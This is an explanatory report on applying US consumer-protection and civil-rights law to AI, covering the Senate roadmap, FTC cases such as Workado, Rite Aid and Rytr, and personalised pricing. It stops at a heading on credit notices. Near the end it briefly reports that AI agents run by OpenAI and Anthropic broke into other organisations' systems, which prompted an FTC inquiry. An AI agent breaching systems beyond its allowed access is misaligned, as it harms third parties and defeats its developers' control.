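# Applying US Consumer-Protection and Civil-Rights Law to AI, and Closing the Gaps

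## What the Senate roadmap asked for, and the laws behind it

Companies in the United States use software to rank job applicants, price loans and screen tenants. Congress has passed no general statute on artificial intelligence, so the rules for these uses come mostly from older law. Consumer-protection statutes govern how businesses treat the public, and civil-rights statutes forbid discrimination in work, credit and housing. Legislators wrote most of these statutes between 1914 and 1990 with human decision-makers in mind. It is less clear how well they work for automated decision systems, which are programs that make such decisions or contribute to them.

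In May 2024, four senators published "Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence", a 31-page policy paper soon known as the roadmap. Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who then led the Senate majority, had formed the working group with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The roadmap covers topics from chip research to space debris. The section relevant to consumers and job applicants, "High Impact Uses of AI", is about two pages long. In it, the senators wrote that existing laws, including those on consumer protection and civil rights, need to apply "consistently and effectively" to AI systems and to their developers, deployers and users. A developer builds or substantially modifies a system; a deployer, such as a bank or an employer, uses it to make decisions about people.

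The senators then wrote that the opacity of some automated systems "may be unacceptable" where US law demands that someone be able to tell how they work. They were pointing to existing laws that require an account of the decision, not proposing to make every system explainable. Few laws have this requirement. The clearest example is in credit, where a lender generally has to tell a rejected applicant why.

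For everything else, the senators encouraged the Senate's committees to "consider identifying" gaps in how existing law applies to AI within their jurisdictions and, as needed, to draft language to fill them. That language should let regulators get information directly relevant to enforcing existing law and, if necessary, place requirements such as transparency, explainability, and testing and evaluation on high-risk uses, case by case. The roadmap uses similarly soft wording throughout and sets no deadline.

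The senators were even more cautious about bias. Discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the intent. The senators acknowledged that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact", but took no position themselves. They encouraged committees to explore how AI may affect parts of the population differently, "both positively and negatively". Yet they also wrote that AI uses should not "directly or inadvertently" violate existing antidiscrimination laws, and by including "inadvertently" they conceded that a company can break those laws without meaning to.

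The senators made more requests about finance than about any other sector. They supported Section 3 of S. 3050, a pending bill that would require a regulatory gap analysis in the financial sector. They also encouraged legislation to ensure that financial firms use accurate and representative data in their models and that regulators have the tools to enforce the law. On housing, they asked committees to investigate the opportunities and risks of AI, with a focus on transparency and accountability, while "recognizing the utility of existing laws and regulations". On fraud, they asked committees to explore ways to deter people from using AI to deceive, particularly when the targets are elderly people or veterans. They made no request about hiring software, although hiring was one of the topics on which they consulted experts.

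### The forum of 1 November 2023

The group held that consultation in private, in nine "AI Insight Forums" in the autumn of 2023. The fourth, on high-impact uses, met for two hours on 1 November. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists sixteen participants. They included the chief executive of Upstart, an online lender that uses AI to assess borrowers; the chief scientist of Capital One; the head of the National Fair Housing Alliance; and Cathy O'Neil, who runs a firm that audits algorithms.

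Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*, said that talk of future doomsday scenarios should not hide the harm deployed systems were already doing to people. He said a lender whose model learns from biased data could repeat that bias in loan denials and credit scores, and he gave similar examples from medicine and from facial recognition in criminal justice.

Two comments from the floor raised problems that existing law has to cover. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, raised discrimination, telling Miller that lending models are not as fair as they could be and that few guardrails or accountability mechanisms push banks to look for fairer ones. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, said that some products, such as software that scores job candidates from video, do not appear to work for anybody, whatever their race or sex. He wanted mandatory transparency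 about how well such tools perform, and suggested minimum performance requirements for the most consequential decisions. Selling a tool that does not do what the seller claims is first of all a matter for consumer-protection law.

The format limited how far these discussions went. Harrison said she never got a second chance to speak about lending. Several people in the room told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, chief executive of the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable share of the speaking time.

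In *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, Schumer (2023) nonetheless said the discussion had made clear that Washington "must be involved" in setting up safeguards against biased systems. Six months later, the roadmap replaced that statement with "some have concerns". The most likely explanation comes from Young, who told the Washington Post that the group had embraced vagueness where it needed to in order to reach agreement, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

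### How people received it

Most civil-rights and consumer groups were unhappy with the roadmap. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected their statements in the days after the roadmap's publication. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, counted three uses of the word "bias" in the roadmap, two of them in the appendix. Schumer had said "bias" or "biased" six times in his short opening remarks at the forum. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law compared the roadmap to a treadmill.

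Few of these critics disputed that existing law covers AI, and Access Now, a digital-rights group, welcomed the bipartisan support for that position. The critics objected that the senators had stopped there. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union wanted Congress to reinforce existing civil-rights law by requiring that people be told when AI figures in a decision about them, that systems be audited, that those whose harms nobody can mitigate be withdrawn, and that people have access to a human alternative. Hewitt pointed to his organisation's model bill, which would prohibit algorithmic discrimination, require testing for bias before and after deployment, and give people a right to an explanation. State legislators have since written several of these ideas into law, in varying strengths.

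In the Center for American Progress' *Congress Must Go Beyond the AI Roadmap To Truly Protect Americans*, Patrick Gaspard, who then led the think tank, welcomed the bipartisan agreement and urged committees to build on it. But he noted that the senators had identified only one use of AI to prohibit, social scoring, and argued that biased and discriminatory tools "also must be banned, full stop".

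The harshest response was Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), a counter-report by thirteen organisations, including the AI Now Institute and Color of Change. The groups attacked the process as much as the roadmap itself. The senators had held all nine forums in private, and by the groups' count 41 percent of the participants had ties to the technology industry. The groups sorted 206 existing resources on AI's harms into eleven areas, including racial justice, labour, consumers and poverty, and called for enforceable law in each. They overstated one complaint, that the high-impact forum had no critics of law-enforcement technology. In Miller's account, a labour leader answered Ton-That directly with examples of facial recognition that employers and police had used against workers and protesters. The groups' central charge, that the roadmap commits Congress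 to nothing on civil rights, is a fair reading of the text.

Others liked the paper for that reason. *Senate AI Working Group’s Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), praised the move away from "preemptive regulation" and cited R Street analyst Adam Thierer's observation that the senators largely avoided a new AI regulator, mandatory licensing and mandatory audits. Richards (2024), at the US Chamber of Commerce, found that many of the more than 80 recommendations matched the Chamber's own. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours light regulation, titled its 2024 response *The Senate’s AI Roadmap Sets America on the Right Course*.

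Supporters and critics therefore read the document in much the same way but disagreed about whether its restraint was good. GZERO Media's *Chuck Schumer’s light-touch plan for AI* observed that, with Congress holding back, President Biden "might just be the AI regulator in chief". Protection would depend on existing statutes and on people willing to enforce them.

### The two bodies of law

Consumer-protection law requires businesses to deal honestly and fairly with the public. The broadest federal provision, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Narrower statutes cover particular industries, such as credit reporting and background checks. Anti-discrimination law covers people who lose a job, a loan or a home because of a protected trait, or because of an unjustified practice that disproportionately harms people who share that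 trait. The two overlap in lending, where one statute both forbids discrimination and requires lenders to give reasons for adverse decisions.

| Federal law | What it covers | Main federal enforcers | Who else can sue under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 (1914) | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Nobody |
| Consumer Financial Protection Act (2010) | Unfair, deceptive or abusive practices in consumer finance | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | State attorneys general |
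| Fair Credit Reporting Act (1970) | Accuracy of reports on consumers, and notices about their use | FTC, CFPB | State attorneys general; consumers, for many of its duties |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) | Discrimination in lending; reasons for refusals | CFPB, FTC, Justice Department, bank regulators | Credit applicants |
| Fair Housing Act (1968) | Discrimination in renting, selling and financing homes | Department of Housing and Urban Development, Justice Department | People whom the discrimination injures |
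| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (1964), Age Discrimination in Employment Act (1967), Americans with Disabilities Act (1990) | Discrimination at work | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | Applicants and workers, after filing a charge with the EEOC |

Every state has its own statute against deceptive business practices. The state's attorney general enforces it, and consumers can usually sue under it too. Most states also have civil-rights statutes that parallel the federal ones.

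The distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact matters more for software than for human managers. Even if a developer leaves race out of a model, the model can pick up patterns in postcode, schooling or spending that track race, without anyone intending it. A plaintiff who has to prove intent will often lose, so much of the legal protection against biased software rests on disparate impact. The test for disparate impact differs somewhat from statute to statute.

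### "No AI exemption"

On 25 April 2023, a year before the roadmap, the heads of four federal enforcement agencies published the *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, which declared that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices". The four were Rohit Chopra of the CFPB, Kristen Clarke of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, Charlotte Burrows of the EEOC and Lina Khan of the FTC. The statement defined automated systems broadly, as software and algorithmic processes, including AI, that automate workflows and help people complete tasks or make decisions.

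Each agency pointed to work it had already done. The CFPB had told lenders that they cannot defend a violation of credit law by saying their model is too complex, opaque or new to explain. The Justice Department had argued in federal court that the Fair Housing Act applies to algorithmic tenant screening. The EEOC had explained to employers how disability law applies to hiring software. The FTC had warned that companies may violate the FTC Act if they use tools with discriminatory effects, make claims about AI without evidence, or deploy AI before assessing its risks. It had also made firms destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected.

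The officials also described how a system can go wrong unintentionally. Its training data may be unrepresentative or carry past discrimination forward. Sometimes even the developer cannot see how a model works. Developers may also design a tool without understanding the setting where a customer will use it.

Khan put the position most bluntly in the CFPB's press release the same day: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books". The document added no new law. Its closing note describes it as informational and unenforceable, and one law firm wrote on JD Supra that it broke no new ground and was a tacit admission that comprehensive AI legislation was unlikely soon. The document is good evidence of how four agencies read their statutes in 2023, but it doesn't show how courts would read them. In April 2024 five more federal departments joined the pledge, according to the law firm Gibson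 Dunn (2024), which called the expansion one of the strongest signals yet that the government meant to police AI.

### Four questions for every law

How much any of these statutes protects a person from a bad automated decision depends on four questions.

1. Does the law reach the actor responsible, who may be the software's developer and not the company that used it?
2. Can regulators get the information they need to detect a violation?
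3. Does the affected person learn the reason for the decision?
4. Does anyone enforce the law?

The senators raised the first three themselves. On reach, they named developers and deployers together, and elsewhere in the roadmap asked committees whether new standards were needed to hold either accountable for harm to consumers. Most of the statutes in the table developed around the lender, landlord or employer who deals with the person directly, so regulators have had to argue that they also cover vendors. In August 2022, for instance, the CFPB issued an interpretive rule that treats digital marketers as service providers under consumer-finance law when they use algorithms to choose which customers see an offer.

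The roadmap's request about regulators' access to information addresses the difficulty of spotting a biased model from outside the company that runs it. The CFPB worked around this in 2023 by inviting engineers and data scientists to report discrimination they had seen from the inside, but this approach depends on someone choosing to report.

The senators were vaguer about explainability and did not specify who should receive the explanation. Even if an examiner can inspect a model, a rejected applicant may still not learn why they were rejected. At the 2023 forum, Surya Mattu of Princeton's Digital Witness Lab raised the more basic problem that people may not realise an AI system has judged them. Someone who does not know that has little reason to ask for an explanation or to sue.

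The senators asked that financial regulators have the tools to apply the law, and mostly took for granted that regulators would want to use them. That assumption held in May 2024. By the end of February 2025 all four signatories of the joint statement were out of office, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritise enforcement of disparate-impact liability. The order did not repeal any statute. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs kept whatever rights to sue they already had, but they had no right to sue under Section 5, the broadest of the consumer-protection provisions.

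## False claims and unfair practices under the Federal Trade Commission Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act covers nearly every business that sells or uses AI. A start-up selling a hiring tool, a pharmacy chain scanning shoppers' faces and a retailer setting prices from customer profiles all have to comply with it. It prohibits both deceptive and unfair practices, with a separate test for each. Neither test requires the FTC to prove that the company meant to do harm. The FTC has relied mostly on the prohibition on deception against AI companies, under both President Biden and President Trump.

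### Deception, and the evidence a claim needs

The FTC set out its test for deception in a policy statement of 1983, and most federal appeals courts have since adopted it. The test has three elements:

1. A company makes a statement, leaves something out or follows a practice that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. The consumer who takes the misleading meaning from it is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
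3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

Because the test is only whether a claim is likely to mislead, the FTC does not have to produce a customer who was misled. A seller's honest belief in its product is not a defence.

Before making an objective claim, such as a speed, a success rate or a comparison with a rival, a seller must also have a reasonable basis for it. The amount of evidence required depends on the product, the cost of testing and the harm if the claim is wrong. A seller who cites tests must have them. Running tests after the FTC inquires does not cure the violation.

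The Workado case involved both rules. Workado sold software that classifies text as human or machine writing. It advertised the detector as 98 percent accurate and told buyers it had developed the product on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC, the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing effectively. Independent testers found it 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text, close to the 50 percent expected from a coin toss.

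Those facts easily satisfy the three elements. The 98 percent figure was likely to mislead, because a reasonable buyer would have taken it to apply to ordinary web text, which Workado had named as its development material. The claim was also material, because accuracy is the main reason people buy a detector. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the FTC alleged that the claim was false or misleading, or that Workado had no substantiation when it made it. The second allegation is useful against opaque software because the FTC only has to show that the seller lacked evidence for its number. It can win without working out how accurate a model is or how it reaches its answers.

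The commissioners approved the final order on 28 August 2025. Under the order, Workado may make claims about how well its detectors work only if it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement. The company paid no money. What counts as competent evidence for an AI product remains unsettled. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell & Moring expected the standard to require information about how the developer trained and tested the model.

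The order helps Workado's customers. It provides no notice or remedy to a student whose teacher accuses them of cheating because of the detector, since the student was never a customer. Most AI deception cases have this limit. The FTC protects the buyer of a tool from the seller, and the people the buyer uses the tool to judge benefit only if the seller improves it or stops selling it.

### Operation AI Comply and the cases since

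The Workado case was one of a series that began on 25 September 2024, when the FTC under Lina Khan announced five actions as Operation AI Comply. The best known was against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's, and had employed no lawyers to check it. DoNotPay paid $193,000 and agreed to warn past subscribers about the limits of the service.

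Three of the five cases involved business-opportunity schemes, a much older type of case that FTC staff called "oldies but not-so-goodies", according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. The sellers promised people a steady income from online shops supposedly run by AI. One of these schemes, Ascend Ecom, cost consumers at least $25 million, according to the FTC. The fifth case, against the writing tool Rytr, raised a harder question about the makers of AI tools.

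The cases continued after Khan left in January 2025 and Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, became chairman. The FTC sued Growth Cave in February 2025 over false income claims. In January 2026 it reached a settlement that bans the remaining defendants from selling business opportunities and credit repair, according to the Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer's *FTC Updates* (2026). The FTC also alleged that Air AI had misled small businesses about growth, earnings and refunds. CFO Dive reported that Air AI's settlement includes a judgment of $18 million, of which the operators will pay $50,000 because they cannot afford more. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms over an AI marketing service called "Active Listening", which the FTC alleged did not do what the firms claimed.

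| Company | What the FTC objected to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Evolv | Claims about how well its AI security scanners detect weapons | Settlement, November 2024; some schools could cancel their contracts |
| DoNotPay | A chatbot presented as a substitute for a lawyer | $193,000; order of January 2025 |
| IntelliVision | A claim that its facial recognition had no racial or gender bias | Order of January 2025; no payment |
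| Cleo AI | Misleading claims about the size and timing of cash advances | $17 million; settlement of March 2025 |
| accessiBe | A claim that its AI tool could make any website accessible to disabled people | $1 million; order of April 2025 |
| Workado | "98 percent" accuracy in detecting AI text | Order of August 2025; no payment |
| Growth Cave | False income claims | Sales bans, January 2026 |
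| Air AI | Claims about growth, earnings and refunds | $18 million judgment, $50,000 to pay; March 2026 |
| Cox Media Group and two others | "Active Listening" marketing service | $930,000 in total; August 2026 |

The IntelliVision case is closest to the concerns behind the Senate roadmap. The FTC alleged that the company had no adequate evidence for its claim of zero bias, and that it had trained its software on the faces of about 100,000 people, not the millions it advertised. The commissioners had to decide only whether the company could support its claims, not whether biased facial recognition is unlawful. This approach therefore does not reach a vendor that makes no claims about bias.

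DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts the Active Listening case as the thirteenth since 2024 over exaggerated claims about AI. In seven of the last eight, the seller was addressing other businesses. This helps employers and landlords who buy screening software, since they can complain to the FTC about a vendor that misled them. It also suggests that the FTC has focused on claims made to businesses. The commissioners have since proposed also using deception law against companies that secretly steer their models' answers away from accuracy. DiResta's *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* dates this proposal to July 2026.

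### Fraud with AI tools, and the Rytr reversal

Section 5 applies to fraud committed with AI just as it applies to fraud committed by telephone. Since April 2024 the FTC has also had an impersonation rule, which bans posing as a government body or a business and lets the agency seek refunds and penalties in court. The rule covers using a cloned voice to pose as a caller from a bank. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Charges Marketer With Using Deceptive Search Advertising And Fake Reviews* (2026) describes a recent suit in which the FTC accuses GovAssist of using search advertisements and official-looking web pages to pose as a government passport service.

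The rule that took effect in 2024 does not cover a caller who imitates someone's grandson. Khan's Commission proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals and holding companies liable for supplying tools to customers they know, or have reason to know, will use them for impersonation, but it did not finish that work. Posing as a relative to deceive someone still breaks Section 5, but the FTC cannot seek penalties for a first violation of Section 5 alone, and the people behind such calls are often abroad or hard to find. Regulators therefore have a strong reason to pursue the companies that make the tools.

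The FTC tried to do that in Rytr. Rytr sold a writing assistant with an option that produced customer reviews. A subscriber typed a few words and got back a detailed review, often with specifics the subscriber had never supplied. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* recounts the FTC's allegations that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, and that the option's "likely only use" was to help people post fake ones. The FTC alleged that Rytr gave others the means to deceive, a form of liability that lawyers call "means and instrumentalities", and that offering the service was unfair in itself. Rytr settled, and on 16 December 2024 the commissioners voted, over the dissents of Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, to ban it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

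On 22 December 2025, the two remaining commissioners, Ferguson and Mark Meador, set aside the Rytr order. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action under Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed the FTC to review its past orders and change or drop any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners wrote that the original complaint had not described a violation.

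They accepted that a toolmaker can be liable, and listed three situations in which courts or the Commission had found it so: the supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material to pass on to the public, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to break Section 5. In their view, Rytr fit none of these. It had written no marketing material for others, and the FTC had acknowledged that the product had an honest use, since a real customer might want a first draft of a real review. The records showed heavy use, but the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew of any fake review, or even that anyone had published one. Ferguson had argued in his 2024 dissent that the theory used against Rytr would also condemn the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones.

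The commissioners rejected the unfairness charge because the FTC had not shown a likely injury to consumers and had no evidence that the harms outweighed the benefits.

There is a reasonable case for the original order. Unlike a pencil, Rytr's software supplied the false details, and a subscriber who generates thousands of reviews in a month is very unlikely to be describing personal purchases. The ban left the rest of the product alone, and stopping one supplier is far easier than tracing thousands of anonymous reviewers. The commissioners' account of the benefits is also weak. They relied partly on the FTC's own description of a service that produces "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly", which is a benefit only if the reviews are true.

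Their argument about the missing evidence was stronger. The nearest precedent, FTC v. Neovi (2010), concerned a website that created and delivered cheques drawn on whatever account a customer named, without checking that the customer had authority over it. The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court held the operator liable for an unfair practice, even though fraudsters had given the instructions. But those fraudsters had taken real money from real accounts. The FTC could have looked for published fake reviews and traced them to Rytr. If it had found any, the set-aside would have been much harder to justify.

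No court has ruled on either version, because Rytr consented both to the ban and to its removal. A later Commission could revive the theory. A toolmaker that knows about a customer's fraud risks liability even under Ferguson's reading. The fraudulent reviewers face a greater risk because a separate FTC rule has banned fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, since October 2024.

### Unfairness, and Rite Aid

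A practice can be unfair regardless of what the company said. Under the test Congress wrote into the Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions: it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury themselves, and benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it. The Commission may treat established public policy as evidence, but not as the main basis for its finding.

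In December 2023 the FTC applied this test to Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. Staff and contractors had built a database with tens of thousands of entries on people the company suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. Many of the pictures were low-quality images from security cameras or employees' phones. When the system matched a shopper to an entry, staff got an alert on their phones, often with an instruction to approach the person or make them leave.

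The FTC alleged that the system made thousands of false matches. Over five days it matched one entry to people in more than 130 shops, from New York to Los Angeles. Employees followed customers around, accused them in front of friends and relatives, searched them and called the police. They stopped and searched an eleven-year-old girl because of a false match. False alerts were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in mainly white ones.

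The allegations fit each part of the test. A false accusation of theft, a search or a police call is a substantial injury, even if the shopper loses no money. Shoppers could not avoid it, because Rite Aid did not tell them about the system and discouraged staff from mentioning it. Catching shoplifters was a benefit, but the FTC argued that Rite Aid could have kept much of that benefit and avoided much of the harm by taking ordinary precautions. It alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, enforced standards for picture quality, trained its staff properly or tracked how often the alerts were false.

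Rite Aid settled and agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years. Before using any other automated biometric system, it must set up a programme to test for and control the risks, and shut the system down if it cannot control them. It paid no fine and said it disagreed with the allegations, which concerned a pilot in a limited number of shops that it had ended more than three years earlier. Because the case settled, no judge has tested the FTC's reasoning, though it is influential.

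The FTC has applied the same reasoning to automated decisions that have nothing to do with faces or race. Mondaq's *What The Platform Says. What The Platform Does* describes the FTC's complaint against the food-delivery company Grubhub, whose fraud-detection software blocked diners who loaded large or multiple gift cards. Grubhub froze their balances without telling them that they were blocked, why, or how to object. Of the diners blocked in one month, more than 97 percent never got their accounts back. The FTC called this unfair. This charge comes close to a right to an explanation and an appeal. Section 5 contains neither, however, and the FTC could insist on them only if a company had caused a substantial injury.

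### Deleting models

The Rite Aid settlement also required the company to delete the pictures it had collected and any algorithms that it or its vendors had developed from them. The FTC had first ordered such a deletion in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to destroy the models it had developed. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, welcomed this as a correction, because the agency had let earlier offenders keep technology built from improperly obtained data. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from children's data collected without parental consent.

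Without deletion, a company can apologise for how it got the data, pay a settlement and keep the product. The FTC can also require deletion where it cannot impose fines. In most of these cases, though, it did so because of how the company had obtained or kept the data, and it would not have that ground against a developer that trained a biased model on lawfully obtained data. The FTC went a little further in Rite Aid, where its main complaint was about how the company had used the system. None of these companies had built a large general-purpose model. If the developer of such a model had mixed improperly obtained data with billions of other documents, deletion could mean scrapping the whole product, so the developer would be far more likely to fight in court.

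### Whether discrimination is an unfair practice

Rite Aid's false alerts showed a racial disparity, but the settlement did not resolve whether discrimination is in itself an unfair practice under Section 5. Federal law on public accommodations covers hotels, restaurants and theatres but not most shops, and the main statutes on credit, housing and work do not apply to someone browsing in a store. If discrimination is in itself an unfair practice, Section 5 covers much of what these laws leave out.

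Under Lina Khan, the FTC took the view that discrimination is an unfair practice. In October 2022 it charged Passport Automotive Group, a car dealer near Washington, with making Black and Latino customers pay more in fees and financing costs. It alleged unfairness as well as violations of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. On this view, discriminatory pricing meets all three conditions for unfairness. Paying more because of race is a substantial injury, buyers cannot avoid extra charges they don't know about, and no benefit outweighs the harm.

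Christine Wilson, a Republican commissioner, objected to the unfairness counts. Opponents of the theory argue that Congress has addressed discrimination in specific statutes, each with its own list of protected traits, sectors and defences, and that reading a general ban into the word "unfair" bypasses those choices. A federal judge in Texas accepted much the same argument in September 2023, in a case the US Chamber of Commerce brought against the CFPB, whose statute defines unfairness in almost identical terms. He held that Congress had not clearly given the bureau power to police discrimination as an unfair practice. The ruling does not bind the FTC, but any company the agency sued on this theory would cite it.

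The Khan side has the stronger argument about the literal text, but the opponents have the stronger argument about what Congress expected. Courts have recently been reluctant to let agencies find large new powers in old general words, so the theory would probably struggle if a company litigated it. It is unlikely to reach a court soon, given Trump's April 2025 order against disparate-impact enforcement. Rite Aid suggests a more modest approach of treating unequal error rates as part of the injury from a careless system, without claiming that discrimination alone is unfair.

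### Personalised pricing

Ferguson's Commission has been more willing to act on prices that companies set from personal data. On 19 August 2026 it asked for comments on the *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026). The commissioners argued that people know ride-hailing fares move with local supply and demand, and that insurers and lenders price each customer's risk. In a supermarket or on a retailer's website, however, shoppers reasonably assume that everyone else sees the same price at the same time. A retailer that quietly bases prices on its estimate of each customer's willingness to pay is therefore likely to deceive them.

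The draft also applies the unfairness test. Paying the higher price may be a substantial injury. Customers cannot reasonably avoid it if the retailer conceals that the price is personalised. If they knew, they could shop elsewhere, browse privately or correct wrong data about themselves. Any benefits of personalised pricing don't depend on concealing it.

A seller in such a market should clearly disclose that the price is personalized, the basis for it, and the types of data used to set it. Telling customers that a price is "specially selected" for them would not be enough. Examples that would raise concerns include a grocer charging more for milk because several children live in the household, a hotel charging more because the guest is travelling to a funeral, and a ride-hailing company charging more because the passenger doesn't have a competitor's app.

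The commissioners acknowledged that Congress has given them no power to ban personalised pricing outright, that nobody knows how common the practice is, and that economists have found gains for some consumers and losses for others. They took no position on whether a fully disclosed personalised price could still be unfair, and they did not discuss pricing models that charge one racial group more than another. The proposed statement would not bind the public, and the FTC would still have to prove a violation of an existing law. Comments closed on 25 September, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Personalized Pricing Raises the Stakes for Ad Practices and Consumer Privacy*.

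Section 6(b) of the Act lets the FTC demand reports from businesses without accusing them of anything. On 28 October 2026, the FTC used this power to find out what companies actually do, sending orders to nine companies in air travel, ride-hailing, food delivery and retail. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* explains that the companies have 45 days from service to answer, and that their answers must cover how they use personal data to set gig workers' pay and decide who is offered which job. An earlier study, begun in 2024 when Khan led the FTC, had questioned the consultants who sell pricing tools. Under Ferguson, the FTC said it had learned nothing from that study about actual pricing decisions.

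### What limits the agency

The first difficulty is that the FTC cannot seek civil penalties for most first violations of Section 5, so the threat of a penalty is weak for companies it has not already caught. It can seek them if a company breaks an FTC rule or an existing order, or knowingly does something that the Commission has already condemned in a litigated case. Workado therefore paid nothing for its 98 percent claim, but further unsupported claims would breach its order and could bring penalties of up to $53,088 per violation on the 2025 scale.

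Since 2021, it has been harder for the FTC to get refunds for consumers. For decades the agency sued in federal court under Section 13(b) of the Act, which allows injunctions, and judges also ordered companies to return the money. In AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021), a lower court had ordered a payday lender to pay $1.27 billion. The Supreme Court held unanimously that Section 13(b) does not authorise such awards. The FTC can still recover money under Section 19, but it must either show that the company broke an FTC rule, or first win an administrative case and then prove in court that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

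Since then the agency has had good reason to add a more specific law to a Section 5 charge whenever it can. Inside Privacy's *FTC Challenges Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims* notes that the agency accused Cleo AI, which used an AI risk classifier to set its cash advances, of breaking a federal law on online subscriptions as well as Section 5. Schemes that sell business opportunities also have their own rules. A vendor that exaggerates a hiring tool's accuracy usually breaks no such rule, so it is among the hardest companies to make pay.

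The FTC also has no general power to make companies audit their systems or report the results. It can demand documents and testimony once it opens an investigation, and it can order reports under Section 6(b), but it needs some reason to look at a particular company or industry. It gets ongoing tests and assessments only through orders against individual companies, as it did with Rite Aid. In August 2022, Khan's Commission invited comments on possible rules for commercial data use, including automated decisions and discrimination, but it never published a proposed rule.

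Section 5 does not cover banks, air carriers or most non-profit organisations. The FTC can order an airline to explain its fares, but must leave any action over them to the Department of Transportation. Consumers cannot sue under Section 5, so its enforcement depends on which cases the commissioners choose to pursue. All the commissioners have been Republicans since Trump dismissed the two Democratic members in March 2025.

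### The 2026 inquiry into AI companies

Those commissioners are now running the agency's largest investigation of the AI industry. A small precedent came in 2023, when the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page letter about its security practices, handling of personal data and model development. The new inquiry became public on 30 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, the agency took its first steps before OpenAI's disclosure in July.

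On 14 October the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for evidence. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The same day, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately over the safety of ChatGPT.

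The request for marketing materials suggests a deception theory, in which the FTC would compare what the companies told customers about safety with what they knew. That would be an easier case than unfairness, which requires substantial injury to consumers. A break-in at another company during a test does not obviously cause such injury. The reasoning in Rytr is less of an obstacle here, because the developers were running the agents themselves. Ferguson has rejected treating the systems as independent actors. He said at a Reuters event in September that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

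On 26 October, the day Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. Anthropic warned investors in the filing that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The inquiry also includes METR, a research group that both companies had used to analyse the incidents. By 4 November the FTC had announced no legal action against either company and had given no date for the testimony.

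## The right to a reason and to accurate data in credit and screening decisions

The FTC had to argue that it was unfair for Grubhub to block diners' accounts without telling them why. No such argument is needed in lending, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has required lenders since 1976 to give specific reasons to the people they turn down. A lender that uses a machine-learning model therefore has to be able to work out what those reasons are. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) gives people rights over the data that others use to judge them in lending, hiring, renting and insurance. It mostly lets them see and correct the data, and seldom requires anyone to explain the decision.

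### What a lender must tell a rejected applicant

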